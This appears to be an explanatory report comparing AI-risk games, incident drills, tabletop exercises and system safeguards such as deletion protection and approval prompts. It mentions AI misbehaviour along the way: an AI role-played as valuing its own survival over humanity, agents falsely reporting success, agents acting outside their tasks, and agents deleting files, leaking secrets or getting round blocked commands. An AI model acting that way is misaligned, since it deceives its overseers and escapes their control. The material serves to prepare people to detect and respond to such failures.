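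The facilitators sorted what they saw into twelve recurring patterns. When research is public, the companies almost always start to race. They spend a lot of time telling governments how important safety is, then put off their own safety work until just before the end. Players on government teams tend to deal with the previous problem, for instance by working on misinformation while a company is automating jobs on a large scale. In quite a few games, whoever is in second place attacks the leader to stop it from finishing.

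Agreements to slow down or jointly develop the technology were rare and often failed. After the parties agree to a treaty, the facilitator secretly asks each one whether it will comply, and usually at least one will not. In *The Choice Before Us*, by contrast, the framework tends to detect cheating. People who each played only one of these games could come away with quite different ideas of what treaties can do.

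The result that best supports the case for games is that no team ever delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the choice of waiting. Yet at least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to. Many of them presumably already knew the argument for caution and could have explained it.

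This suggests that knowing about a race does little to stop people from joining one, though it doesn't show that the same people would rush in real life. They were playing executives and politicians, and may have done what they thought such people would do. The game was also ending, so a failed gamble had no consequence beyond an unhappy end to the story. Some groups did better by acting sooner. Pausing before the most advanced systems existed often led to a good ending, and so did cooperation between governments.

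Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their evidence. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it, supplied the observations and co-wrote the paper. They talked to each other between games, so their impressions aren't independent. They filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games. The players were mostly young, well educated and affluent people from Europe and North America, and many came through networks already concerned about AI risk. The game also focuses on large companies, though small startups have built some of the most innovative products.

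Some of the patterns come partly from the rules. The designers set up the game so that companies would get ahead of governments that didn't act early. They also made AI progress faster than they expected it to be, to get players thinking about speed, though the fast version turned out to be surprisingly accurate. A game in which governments fall behind is therefore a good way to show players how that could happen, but it is weak evidence that it will.

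The facilitators believe that the game can change players' minds a great deal. They say it makes very large changes from AI easier to discuss, shows how other people's plans can defeat a good strategy, and draws attention to cybersecurity, which players often neglect until somebody steals their work. They describe these as impressions formed during and just after play, and say that a separate study of players, using surveys and interviews, is under way.

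A related exercise follows *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI surpasses humans by the end of 2027. Steven Adler, an AI researcher, joined about a dozen people for a session in which each 30-minute round represented a few months. He played the AI. A dice roll at the start set its values, making it willing to put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. Adler had to make plans for such a system, not just read a description of one, and he found the perspective interesting. He also points out the obvious flaw that a superintelligence would have made better plans than he did.

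### What players learn, on average

Behavior during a game and comments afterwards do not establish how much players learned. Researchers have measured learning in thousands of people who played other educational games, mostly about school subjects, health or job skills. Those games were not about incentives, so the results apply to AI games only by analogy.

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Instructional Effectiveness of Computer-Based Simulation Games* (Sitzmann, 2011) covered adult trainees. Clark, Tanner-Smith and Killingsworth (2016) covered students from school to university, and a 2023 review covered games in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). *Effectiveness of Digital Serious Games on Knowledge and Attitudes in Public Health* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, April 2026) pooled randomised trials. *A meta-analysis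 with examination of moderators of student cognition* (Lamb, Annetta and colleagues, 2018) included simulations as well as games. All of these compared games with something else, while *A Meta-analysis of Learning Outcomes in Serious Games and Narrative Synthesis* (Florea, Pintea and colleagues, 2026) compared the same players before and after they played.

| Meta-analysis | Compared with | Studies | Average result |
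|---|---|---|---|
| Sitzmann | Other teaching, or none | 65 | Factual knowledge 11% higher, skills 14%, retention 9%, confidence 20% |
| Clark, Tanner-Smith and Killingsworth | No game | 57 | Learning 0.33 |
| The 2023 STEM review | Conventional teaching | 86 | Learning 0.624 |
| Huang and colleagues | Traditional education | 40 | Knowledge 0.66, attitudes 0.50 |
| Lamb and colleagues | Traditional teaching | 46 | Cognition 0.67, attitudes and feelings 0.51, behaviour 0.04 |
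| Florea and colleagues | The same players before the game | 9 | Learning 0.637 |

Except for Sitzmann's percentages, the results are effect sizes, measured in standard deviations. An effect of 0.33 means the average player scores higher than about 63% of the comparison group, and an effect of 0.624 means higher than about 73%.

The gain of 0.637 that Florea and colleagues report looks much like the other figures, but it shows only that players learned, not whether they would have learned as much from reading. People who spend an hour with a textbook also know more afterwards, and some improve simply because they are taking the test for the second time.

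The controlled comparisons are better evidence, and they favour games, though by how much is less certain. Sitzmann found strong signs of publication bias, meaning studies with disappointing results were less likely to be published, so the true advantage is probably smaller than her averages suggest. The 2023 review found no such signs in the studies it covered. Results in the trials that Huang and colleagues pooled varied far more than chance would explain, so their average of 0.66 doesn't predict much about how well a new game will work.

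Part of the variation comes from design. In the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Can Typical Educational Games Support Learning Within Curriculum?*, Clark's team conclude that a game's design matters as much as the fact that it is a game, and point out that not all books are good for learning either. The 2023 review also pooled studies that added a feature to an existing game. Features meant to help players learn the material raised results by 0.432, while features meant to make the game more enjoyable raised them by only 0.175. Sitzmann found that trainees learned no more from entertaining games than from plainer ones.

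Repetition seems to help as well. Sitzmann found larger gains when trainees could return to the game as often as they liked. Huang and colleagues found an effect size of 0.76 on knowledge for games spread over several sessions and 0.43 for single sessions. Most people probably play a free browser game about AI only once, and some may not finish it.

Lamb and colleagues found that games improved what students knew and how they felt about learning, but hardly changed their behaviour. The effect on behaviour in the table is 0.04, which means the average player does better than about 52% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if games had no effect. Behaviour in educational studies may have little to do with how an engineer handles a live system, so this doesn't prove that AI games fail. But better knowledge and attitudes don't guarantee a change in behaviour. Lamb and colleagues also report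 that the benefits didn't seem to persist at university level and above, which is where most people who supervise AI agents would be.

One of the few large trials of games for teaching about AI raises a similar doubt. Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Game-based learning for asynchronous AI literacy course*, studied a compulsory course that 4,898 first-year students took online in their own time. Students' scores rose for understanding AI, using it and their attitudes to it. Their scores for ethical learning did not rise significantly, although in interviews students described more interest in the ethics of AI.

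These are before-and-after gains with no comparison group. They come from the 311 students, about 6% of the course, who gave usable answers to both surveys and may well have paid more attention than the rest. The lack of a clear gain in ethics, the area closest to deciding whether a risk is acceptable, is still notable because any bias in the surveys probably favored the course.

### Active teaching without a game

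Sitzmann's results contain a more direct objection to the case for games. Trainees who used a game usually learned more than comparison groups that got passive teaching or no extra teaching, but they learned less than comparison groups that did something active. About 16% of the games in her analysis mostly presented material to read or watch, and these did no better than lectures, discussions and assignments.

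So the benefit seems to come from having to do something with the material, and a game is only one way to arrange that. A teacher could hand out the table of the two laboratories with the numbers missing, have students work them out, and ask each pair to choose in secret whether to check or rush. The exercise would take perhaps ten minutes, need no software, and avoid the 80-minute wait for the consequence.

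Defenders of games reasonably reply that most people will never sit in that classroom. Nick wrote for relatives who would otherwise read an article or, more likely, nothing. Games do well compared with passive alternatives like these. A browser game can also reach another thousand people at almost no extra cost, whereas *Intelligence Rising* needs a trained facilitator for half a day.

The reply is weaker for a company that is training its own engineers. It has them in the building and could pay someone to teach an active session on its own systems and incidents. Sitzmann found that games worked best as a supplement to other teaching. A short game about incentives might make a good first half-hour before a discussion of which of the company's own deadlines and budgets reward people for skipping a check.

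The classroom exercise is already close to a simple game. The students choose before they know the answer, the numbers favor the wrong choice, and they see the consequences when the pairs compare results. The mechanism requires nothing more, and the evidence on entertaining features suggests that the students would lose little without graphics.

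## The case for rehearsal by the team that would respond

Students who play the game of the two laboratories in a classroom can learn why people skip checks, but not whether anyone at their next employer knows how to switch off an agent at three in the morning. People who favour rehearsal by the real team think many incidents depend on local facts like this, and that a team discovers those facts only by using its own tools and plans.

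Google's simulated earthquake and Alexey Grigorev's lost database fit this view. Google's engineers presumably knew their services well but couldn't log in to their workstations. Grigorev found out around midnight that he needed a more expensive support contract to get a quick answer. A general-purpose simulator could have taught them more about servers and databases without revealing either problem.

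Suppose a good response needs five things: someone notices the fault, someone diagnoses it, the right person answers the phone, that person has access to the system, and the written procedure still works. If each independently has a 90% chance of going well (an invented figure), all five go well 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Training that made diagnosis perfect would raise this only to 66% (0.9⁴).

Individual training would matter more if engineers often misdiagnosed incidents. If they got the diagnosis right only half the time, all five steps would go well in 33% of incidents, and perfect diagnosis would double that. So the case for team rehearsal is strongest where the individuals are already competent.

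### A Wheel of Misfortune session

Site reliability engineers keep large online services running and take turns being on call, which means answering alerts at any hour. Google's *Accelerating SREs to On-Call and Beyond* describes a role-play called Wheel of Misfortune, which teams ideally hold every week. A game master prepares a scenario, often from a past outage that newer colleagues were not there for, and picks two people to play the on-call engineers. They hear about an alert and have 30 to 60 minutes to find the cause while the rest of the team watches.

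The two on-callers say what they would check or do, and the game master tells them what they would see. If they need help from another team, the game master plays that team too. Robert Kennedy, a former Google engineer, compares the exercise to Zork, an early text adventure. Unlike Zork or Julia Evans's debugging puzzles, a human game master can respond to an action nobody planned for.

The team behind GOV.UK Platform as a Service, which hosted online services for the British government, ran its first session in 2021 and described it in *Wheel of Misfortune* (2021). Lee, the technical lead, began by listing ways the platform could break, how to fix each one and who it would affect. The organisers turned the list into a script with clues.

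On the day, a volunteer spun an on-screen wheel to choose the scenario, and the team started a stopwatch. Lee and Jenny, the delivery manager, set the scene: it is a cold, rainy evening, everyone is asleep, and the phone rings. An automated call reports that three smoke tests in a row have failed. (A smoke test is a quick check that the basic functions of a system work.)

The engineers then said what they would look at first and what they expected to find, and wrote their thoughts in a template. Colleagues acting as communications leads joined them to help judge how serious the incident was and decide what to email the platform's tenants, who owned the services running on it. Lee answered questions and steered the discussion. The engineers identified the cause and the group agreed on the steps to fix it, while one person recorded the decisions and the reasons for them.

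The email shows what a solo game leaves out. Someone has to tell the tenants what is wrong before the engineers know, and has to interrupt the engineers to find out, whereas the player in a browser trainer can investigate without being interrupted.

The GOV.UK team said the session was useful and taught people about unfamiliar kinds of failure. This is a first impression from one workshop, so we can't tell from it whether the team handled its next real incident any better. The team also learned that at least one facilitator must know the service well, because nobody can script an answer to every question.

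The session can be only as accurate as the game master's beliefs. If Lee wrongly thinks that a full disk sets off an alert, he will announce the alert, and the whole team will come to share his mistake. Sanecki, who has written a guide to the game, suggests that teams can also use it to check that monitoring works the way they think it does, but somebody would have to open the real dashboard during the session and perhaps trigger a test alert.

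### Breaking something real

A live drill doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs about how the system would behave, because the trainees work on the system itself. Google's engineers prefer to use a complete copy of a service that they can temporarily disconnect from real users. They send it artificial traffic that resembles the normal load. An experienced engineer then introduces a fault, such as a wrong setting or a memory leak, and the trainees find and repair it with the tools they would use at work.

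Google's search team also runs a quarterly drill called "Let's burn a search cluster to the ground!", in which it deliberately damages a group of servers a little at a time:

1. The group discusses which measurements might change as the damage gets worse.
2. Before anyone breaks anything, each participant predicts how the system will react and explains why.
3. The organisers damage the system at chosen points, and everyone compares the predictions with what the monitoring shows.

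Asking for predictions beforehand helps protect against hindsight bias. An engineer who has said aloud that the backup servers will take over can't easily claim afterwards to have expected the crash. Google reports that the drill regularly exposes new bugs, because its systems don't always fail as gracefully as the engineers expect.

Rehearsal can take a lot of staff time. Before trying the wheel, the GOV.UK team had held "game days" on clones of its production system. These often took several days to set up and usually occupied every engineer for a full day, so the team held them infrequently and practised only the more general kinds of failure. For a team of ten, three days of preparation and one day of play come to 13 working days, or about 100 hours. An hour with the wheel takes ten hours of people's time, plus some preparation. The team could hold several such sessions in the time one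 game day takes, and cover a different failure in each.

Using both seems sensible, because the wheel can reveal with little effort that nobody knows who is allowed to shut a service down, while a live drill can reveal that the shutdown command no longer works. Google's engineers don't claim that either is enough, and write that no amount of hypothetical exercises will fully prepare someone for being on call. They also send copies of real alerts to trainees, who follow the incident without being responsible for it, and later let them lead while an experienced colleague watches.

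### What a drill for AI agents would inject

Google designed these drills for ordinary software, but a team could adapt them to the agents it uses. It would need a copy of its system with fictional data and no way to reach real customers. It would also need a relay, a small program between the agent and its tools that normally passes messages between them unchanged. The organisers could then use the relay to cause trouble whenever they chose.

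| Fault | How the organisers stage it | What the team may discover |
|---|---|---|
| A tool times out | The relay carries out the agent's request but never returns an answer | The agent repeats the request, and nobody knows which actions are safe to repeat |
| A false report of success | The relay replies "backup complete" without making a backup | Everyone trusts the report and nobody looks at the backup |
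| An action outside the task | Someone uses the agent's account to open a dummy customer table during an unrelated repair | No alert goes off, or the person who sees it may not stop the agent |
| A fault passed between agents | One agent's file gives prices in pence and the next agent reads them as pounds | The alert reaches a team that can't fix the source |

The timeout can do real damage, although it sounds the least serious. Suppose an agent is issuing a customer a £40 refund. The payment tool sends the money but its reply gets lost, so the agent tries twice more, and the customer receives £120. The team can easily stop the agent at that point, but it also has to find out how many other customers were refunded more than once, and it may discover that its records show only what the agent requested.

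A false report of success tests whether anyone checks the work independently of the agent's account. In the table's example, the agent reports a backup that doesn't exist, and the team can discover this only by looking for the backup or trying to restore from it. Zhang found that real agents also misreport success, so this is probably the least artificial of the four faults.

The organisers may need a person to play the agent and take the action outside its task, since a real agent might not overstep during the drill. The drill would measure how long the team takes to notice the action, to find someone with the authority to act, and to revoke the agent's credentials. The team could record those three times and compare them at the next drill. Because the action is staged, the drill would not measure how often a real agent oversteps.

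When several agents work in sequence, the symptom can appear far from the cause. If a product costs £12.50 and the first agent writes 1250, the second will prepare an invoice for £1,250 and a third may email it to the customer. Stopping the emails leaves the wrong invoices in the accounts, and correcting those invoices won't stop the first agent from making the same error in tomorrow's file. If three teams own the three agents, they have to agree on what to switch off and in what order, which they can't practise in solo exercises.

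A server given the same fault twice will usually fail in a similar way, but an agent may retry blindly in one run and report the problem clearly in the next. A team that sees the agent behave sensibly in a single drill has therefore learned rather little. It would need to repeat the same fault several times, with at least some runs done without the whole team watching.

### Tabletop exercises about AI

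Governments and AI companies mostly use tabletop exercises, which cost less than live drills. In 2024 CISA held two on security incidents involving AI, with companies, other federal agencies and international participants. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the main aims were to find out what these organisations could share with each other during an incident and where their response plans needed improvement.

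CISA used what it learned to draft a playbook for collaboration on such incidents, which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure tried out in the second exercise. It published the playbook in January 2025. This is a good use of a tabletop exercise, because people who try to follow a document together soon find any step where each of them expected someone else to decide.

In the blog post *Thoughts*, Lucas calls the exercise valuable and wants CISA to hold more, but argues that "information sharing" is too broad a problem. Many kinds of information could pass between many different pairs of parties, so organisers should first ask what information each party lacks. For example, a power company may need to know within minutes that someone has stolen the credentials of an agent it uses, while the agent's developer may need the power company's logs. Rehearsing one such exchange would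 probably reveal more than discussing cooperation in general.

The Australian government's guide, the National AI Centre's *Test your scenario* (2026), describes a one-hour exercise for a much smaller group of three to five staff, executives or board members. They see the scenario for the first time on the day. After ten minutes of introduction and ten of discussion, the facilitator spends half an hour adding injects that increase the pressure, and the group uses the last ten minutes to agree on what to do next.

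The guide has three scenarios, involving a chatbot that starts to mislead customers, a recruitment tool that may discriminate, and a grant application in which generative AI has produced inaccurate citations. Its best advice is that the facilitator should follow up on vague answers. If someone says they would check the policy, for example, the facilitator should ask which policy, who owns it and where the organisation has recorded it. Many groups would presumably soon find that they have no such policy.

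The guide tells facilitators to redirect the group whenever the discussion turns to how the AI works, and says they don't need to be experts. The GOV.UK team concluded the opposite about its own sessions, but the two exercises are meant to find different problems. A board that doesn't know how its chatbot works can still find out that nobody is accountable for it, but not whether the button that disables it does anything. None of the scenarios involves an agent that changes a live system, so a company that relies on such agents would have to write its own.

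AI companies hold exercises as well. In October, Curi reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately preparing for the public and political reaction to a catastrophe. They thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. OpenAI told Axios that its "teams discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios" and that it doesn't treat these as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

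Curi writes that the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, because the executives want to influence the laws that would follow a disaster. An exercise like that might reveal that a company has no agreed account of what its models can do, or has nobody politicians would trust to give one. It wouldn't prepare engineers to stop a group of rogue agents. OpenAI's statement is too general for outsiders to tell whether its exercises also cover that, or whether they led the company to change anything.

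All these discussions are limited because participants can say "we would revoke the agent's access" without having to do it. In a live drill, somebody has to find the right screen, and may learn that the only administrator is on holiday. Tabletop exercises are better at finding decisions that nobody has made and duties that nobody has accepted, which people can discover just by talking. During an incident, these gaps can matter as much as a broken command.

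### Hurricane Pam

The case for rehearsing as a team depends on someone fixing the gaps that rehearsal reveals. Official inquiries into two disasters, neither involving AI, show how badly this follow-up can fail.

*Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the US Senate's inquiry into Hurricane Katrina, describes a July 2004 exercise in Louisiana in which more than 300 people from federal, state, local and voluntary organisations planned for a fictional hurricane. State officials had first asked for money in 2000, after a near miss by a real storm. When FEMA, the federal disaster agency, provided it in 2004, the planners had only six weeks. They therefore used the exercise to write a plan rather than to test an existing one, as exercises usually do.

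In the scenario, a slow-moving storm flooded New Orleans, killing 67,000 people and leaving 200,000 to 300,000 needing evacuation afterwards. Hospital generators failed, and many emergency workers were among the victims. When Katrina struck in August 2005, the death toll was far lower, at under 2,000, but the flooding, the stranded residents and the failure of local services were much as the scenario described.

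The planners had also wanted to cover evacuation before the storm, but they dropped it when FEMA found the proposal too expensive. Witnesses told the Senate that other studies had already covered evacuation, whereas hardly anyone had planned for the days after landfall. Dropping evacuation was a defensible choice with limited money. Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006) describes a hearing where Senator Susan Collins was more critical and said that the cuts had also made the simulated storm less severe.

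A follow-up session planned for September 2004 didn't take place because FEMA couldn't find $15,000 for travel. When the participants met again in late July 2005, they judged that their transport planning was less than 10% complete. They wrote a timeline that called for 600 buses and 1,200 drivers to be in place 50 hours before landfall. The city had reserved buses but lacked qualified drivers, and no level of government arranged the rest. The contractor delivered a draft transport plan on 27 August, two days before Katrina arrived.

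Yet the exercise did some good. FEMA staff read the draft plans as the storm approached, and some of the contractor's planners joined the response. Rescue crews saved thousands of people using a method from the exercise, carrying them to the nearest dry ground, where others were to pick them up and take them to medical centres. But many then waited for days without food or water because the vehicles that should have collected them never came.

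The Senate inquiry concludes that the exercise improved the response but that officials applied far too few of its lessons. PBS (2006) reports that a House inquiry also found that officials hadn't fully implemented the lessons. Only two of the more than 200 homeland security exercises listed for 2004 were about hurricanes, according to PBS, which suggests that the government was focused mostly on other threats.

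### Exercise Cygnus

In October 2016, more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal of the British response to pandemic influenza. The scenario began in the seventh week of an outbreak that would infect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. Participants worked through four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee.

The exercise report listed 22 lessons and concluded that the country's plans and capability were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Hospitals and social care couldn't expand fast enough, and departments had planned without talking to each other. If hospitals moved patients into care homes to free beds, the homes would need a lot of support.

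According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024), the government set up a board in March 2017 to act on the lessons. The board completed a draft emergency law and some of the work on managing deaths. Officials then moved to preparing for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal, and the board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019. In June 2020, several months into the pandemic, work on 14 of the 22 lessons was still incomplete. The inquiry doubts that the board would have finished on time even without the interruption.

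Many of the people who needed the findings hadn't taken part or didn't see them. Only 8 of the 42 local resilience forums, which coordinate emergency services in their areas, were involved. The Local Government Association got the report only in 2020, after another organisation went to court.

### The reply that follow-up failed

Defenders of exercises can argue that Pam and Cygnus worked and that governments failed to act on them. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry largely supports this. It concludes that Britain would have been far better prepared if it had properly implemented the lessons of past exercises and if the system the inquiry now proposes had already been in place. That system includes a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, a published report within three months of any civil emergency exercise, and, within six months, an action plan that says who will do what. The UK Government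 (2025) published updates on these recommendations in June.

The reply is convincing about the buses, because a month before the storm the participants knew what was missing and had quantified the shortage. It is less convincing about matters the organisers left out. Cygnus started in week seven, so nobody had to try to stop the virus early, and no British exercise before Covid-19 had tested mass contact tracing or a lockdown. A government that had acted on all 22 lessons would probably still have had to invent those measures during the emergency.

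An exercise may reduce the pressure to act. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the inquiry that hearing about Cygnus and the board had reassured him because there seemed to be a structure to deal with everything. The inquiry says that exercises and reports had become "an end in themselves".

We can't estimate from two cases how often this happens. Public inquiries examine exercises that came before disasters, so they are unlikely to cover a department that bought the equipment a rehearsal showed it needed. Google says that its engineers eagerly fix the bugs they find when they damage a search cluster. This is Google's own account, but it is plausible, because the engineers can often fix those bugs without asking anyone for money, whereas the buses needed drivers, contracts and the involvement of three levels of government.

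A company that rehearses an agent failure will find some problems it can fix quickly and others that take longer. The engineers can replace an expired password the same afternoon. If they discover that the agent's supplier doesn't answer the phone at night, somebody has to renegotiate a contract, and that can easily wait until everyone has forgotten why it mattered. Between 2003 and 2016, the same weaknesses, including testing and hospital capacity, came up repeatedly in British exercises. Repeating a scenario is still worthwhile, because if the team rings the supplier at night in the next drill and again gets no answer, it at least knows that nobody has dealt with the problem.

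## The case for changing systems before training people

The argument for changing systems first is that quick improvements prevent more losses than training does, and keep working when people are tired or in a hurry. For example, a team can find out that a database's deletion protection is off by checking its settings, without rehearsing a deletion. Checking the setting and turning it on takes a few minutes, and protects the database from every engineer and agent, including those who have never attended a drill.

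### The hierarchy of controls

Workplace safety specialists rank protective measures in a "hierarchy of controls". *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US public health agency CDC, lists five levels, starting with those that generally work best. The last column shows one way to apply them to coding agents.

| Level | In a workplace | For a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Stop using a toxic chemical | Give the agent no access to production |
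| Substitution | Use plant-based inks instead of solvent-based ones | Let the agent work on a copy of the database |
| Engineering controls | Barriers, ventilation | Deletion protection, automatic blocking of dangerous commands |
| Administrative controls | Training, job rotation, rest breaks | Training, a rule that somebody reads every plan |
| Personal protective equipment | Respirators, hearing protection | Approval prompts |

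The top three levels work better because they require little of the worker. Even a careless worker can't inhale a chemical that the factory no longer uses. The bottom two, which include training, take continuing effort from workers and their supervisors. Like a respirator, an approval prompt is the last barrier before harm, and it helps only people who use it properly every time.

The comparison isn't exact, because the hierarchy is about keeping people away from hazards. It has no obvious place for a backup, which doesn't prevent a deletion but can make it almost harmless. Elimination also has a drawback, since an agent with no access to production can't repair it.

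### Grigorev's safeguards

Alexey Grigorev started adding safeguards while he was still waiting for AWS to restore his database. As he explains in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, he set up backups that Terraform doesn't manage, so that destroying the infrastructure can't delete them. He put some of them in separate file storage that keeps earlier versions of each file.

He also tests a backup every night. About an hour after AWS makes its usual backup, a program builds a new database from it and runs a simple query to check that the data is readable. The program then stops the new database, so he pays only for storage, and deletes the previous day's copy. This gives him a recent replacement he could switch to in an emergency.

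He turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, though he admits that someone can still remove it from the command line. He also moved the state file to shared storage, so a new laptop can't start with an empty one. Shared storage would have prevented the duplicates that led to the clean-up, but it doesn't make `terraform destroy` any safer, because the shared file always lists the production system.

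Finally, he stopped letting agents run Terraform commands. He now reads every plan and runs the commands himself. This change relies on his attention more than the others do, and he told Rootly that he is probably still overconfident about his Terraform skills.

In the same interview, he argues that blocking particular commands isn't enough, because a capable agent may find another way to do the same thing, and that an agent shouldn't be able to reach production at all. The strongest option was to use separate AWS accounts for development and production, but he decided against it because he thought it was too much work for one person. That seems reasonable for a free course platform with tested backups, though a hospital should probably separate the accounts.

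### How much each measure prevents

Suppose agents attempt 100 dangerous commands in every 100,000 sessions, and human reviewers miss half of them. (All figures here are illustrative.) With no other safeguard, 50 commands cause a loss. Training might cut the share that reviewers miss to 40%, which would leave 40 losses. Deletion protection that works 95% of the time would leave an average of 2.5, even without the training.

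| Safeguards | Calculation | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 100 × 0.5 | 50 |
| Trained reviewers | 100 × 0.4 | 40 |
| Reviewers and deletion protection | 100 × 0.5 × 0.05 | 2.5 |
| Trained reviewers and deletion protection | 100 × 0.4 × 0.05 | 2 |

Training prevents ten losses without the protection but only half a loss with it. To match the protection, training would have to get reviewers to catch 97.5% of dangerous commands. Even if reviewers relied on the protection and stopped checking, there would be only five losses.

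Multiplying the two miss rates is correct only if the safeguards fail independently, which they often don't. Deletion protection, for example, doesn't prevent other kinds of harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In the cases with confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, 39% of the harmful operations deleted files, 44% overwrote or altered them, and 17% leaked secrets.

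If the 100 commands in the example had the same mix, and the protection stopped only deletions, about 31 losses would remain instead of 2.5. Adding the training would reduce them to 25, preventing six losses instead of half of one. The company could also add a control that covers more kinds of harm. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agent noticed and undid the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three.

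Two safeguards can also fail for the same reason. Someone who is sure that a deletion is right will approve the command and may then switch off the protection that blocks it. Grigorev was sure at 11 PM that his deletion was right. A refusal that named the course database might well have made him stop and check, but we can't know.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares two real safeguards, human approval and an automated check. The company paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with an agent. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

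The testers were less likely to refuse the commands that the check missed (6 of 116, or 5%) than those it blocked (15%). Together, the two safeguards would have let through 110 commands, compared with 116 for the check alone and 910 for the testers alone. If the two had failed independently, about 100 commands would have got past both.

Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers weren't working on projects they cared about. A check that blocked every command would score 100%, so the 89% would mean more alongside a false-alarm rate. Even so, the gap between people and software is very wide, though the experiment doesn't show how far training could have narrowed it.

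### Trials of phishing training

The best field evidence on training people to refuse dangerous requests comes from studies of phishing, the use of emails to trick people into revealing passwords or opening harmful files. Many organisations send fake phishing emails to their own staff and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. In two large experiments, researchers randomly chose which employees would get the lesson.

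In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues report on phishing training at UC San Diego Health, a large American health system. Employees who clicked a link in a fake phishing email saw either an error page or one of four lessons, depending on their group. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun tested a lesson at a company with more than 56,000 employees. They also put a warning at the top of the fake emails sent to some participants.

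| | Ho and colleagues | Lain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Employees in the study | 19,789 | 14,733 |
| Duration | 8 months | 15 months |
| Fake emails per person | 8 | 8 |
| Effect of lessons on click rate | 1.7 percentage points lower | About 0.9 points higher |
| Effect of warnings on click rate | Not tested | 6 to 7 points lower |

At the health system, the wording of the email affected click rates much more than the training did. Fewer than 2% of employees clicked on a message about resetting their Outlook password, while 31% clicked on one about vacation policy. An organisation that sent phishing emails that were easier to spot each month would see its click rate fall even if nobody had learned anything, which is why a control group is important.

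Ho and colleagues think the lessons did little partly because people hardly looked at them. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail later than those who saw one but didn't finish. The lesson may have helped, or people who finish lessons may be more careful to begin with.

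At the company, employees in the groups with training clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 times in the groups without it. The training may have given people a false sense of security. In a later questionnaire, 43% of those who remembered the training page said it had made them feel safe. Reading the page was optional, so we can't infer from this result what compulsory training would do.

The warnings cut clicks by about two-thirds, from 3,964 to 1,427 with a short warning and 1,289 with a more detailed one. This result supports the case for changing systems, although a warning still depends on someone reading it. The effect would probably be smaller in everyday use, because only fake phishing emails carried warnings in the experiment, so there were no false alarms.

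Other field studies are mostly discouraging. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) tested 12,511 people at an American financial technology firm and again found training ineffective. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 rounds of fake phishing emails sent to 19,341 university employees. It estimates that clicking and then seeing the lesson made someone 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more likely to click on the next one. Everyone who clicked got a lesson, so the click rather than the lesson could be responsible. Lessons that appealed to emotion or encouraged people to report suspicious emails largely removed the effect, which suggests better lessons are possible.

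The evidence on games is thinner. In *What goes wrong during phishing education?*, Yasin, Fatima and colleagues (2025) built a game that teaches players to judge web addresses, then surveyed the players. Players' knowledge of phishing significantly predicted whether they would avoid it, but how fun they found the game and how easy it was to play did not. The researchers concluded that the game had not succeeded. They relied on survey answers rather than what people did with real emails, so this is a much weaker test than the two trials.

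### From emails to approval prompts

Phishing emails and dangerous approval prompts both arrive among many harmless requests, interrupt people who want to get on with other work, and take one click to accept. The harm may not be visible until later.

People accept nearly all of an agent's requests. Anthropic's August figures show a 97% approval rate, slightly above the 93% it gave earlier. The rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve most of them too. The experiment with paid testers is better evidence, because they refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

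In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, and 43% among the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. People who take more risks may come across more problems, so knowing about incidents doesn't necessarily make anyone careless. But the result suggests that hearing about failures may not be enough to make developers careful.

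Training also can't supply information that the prompt leaves out. Most prompts show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). In Zhong and colleagues' example, an ordinary command to build a program also runs a malicious component that someone else wrote. The prompt gives no sign of this, so even an expert who reads every word would probably approve the command.

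The comparison with phishing is weaker in other ways. Attackers design phishing emails to deceive, whereas an agent that proposes a bad command has usually just made a mistake. An employee loses little by ignoring a suspicious email, but a developer who refuses a command delays their own work. Lain and colleagues also say it is unclear whether their results apply to specialists such as software engineers.

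Training may have more room to improve how people respond to approval prompts than how they respond to phishing emails. Most employees at the health system avoided most of the fake emails without any training, so even an excellent lesson could prevent only a limited number of clicks. The testers in Anthropic's experiment approved 86% of the dangerous commands. The phishing trials also tested lessons on web pages that many people closed at once, so they provide little evidence about an hour-long drill or a game that people choose to play.

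### Somebody has to choose the safeguards

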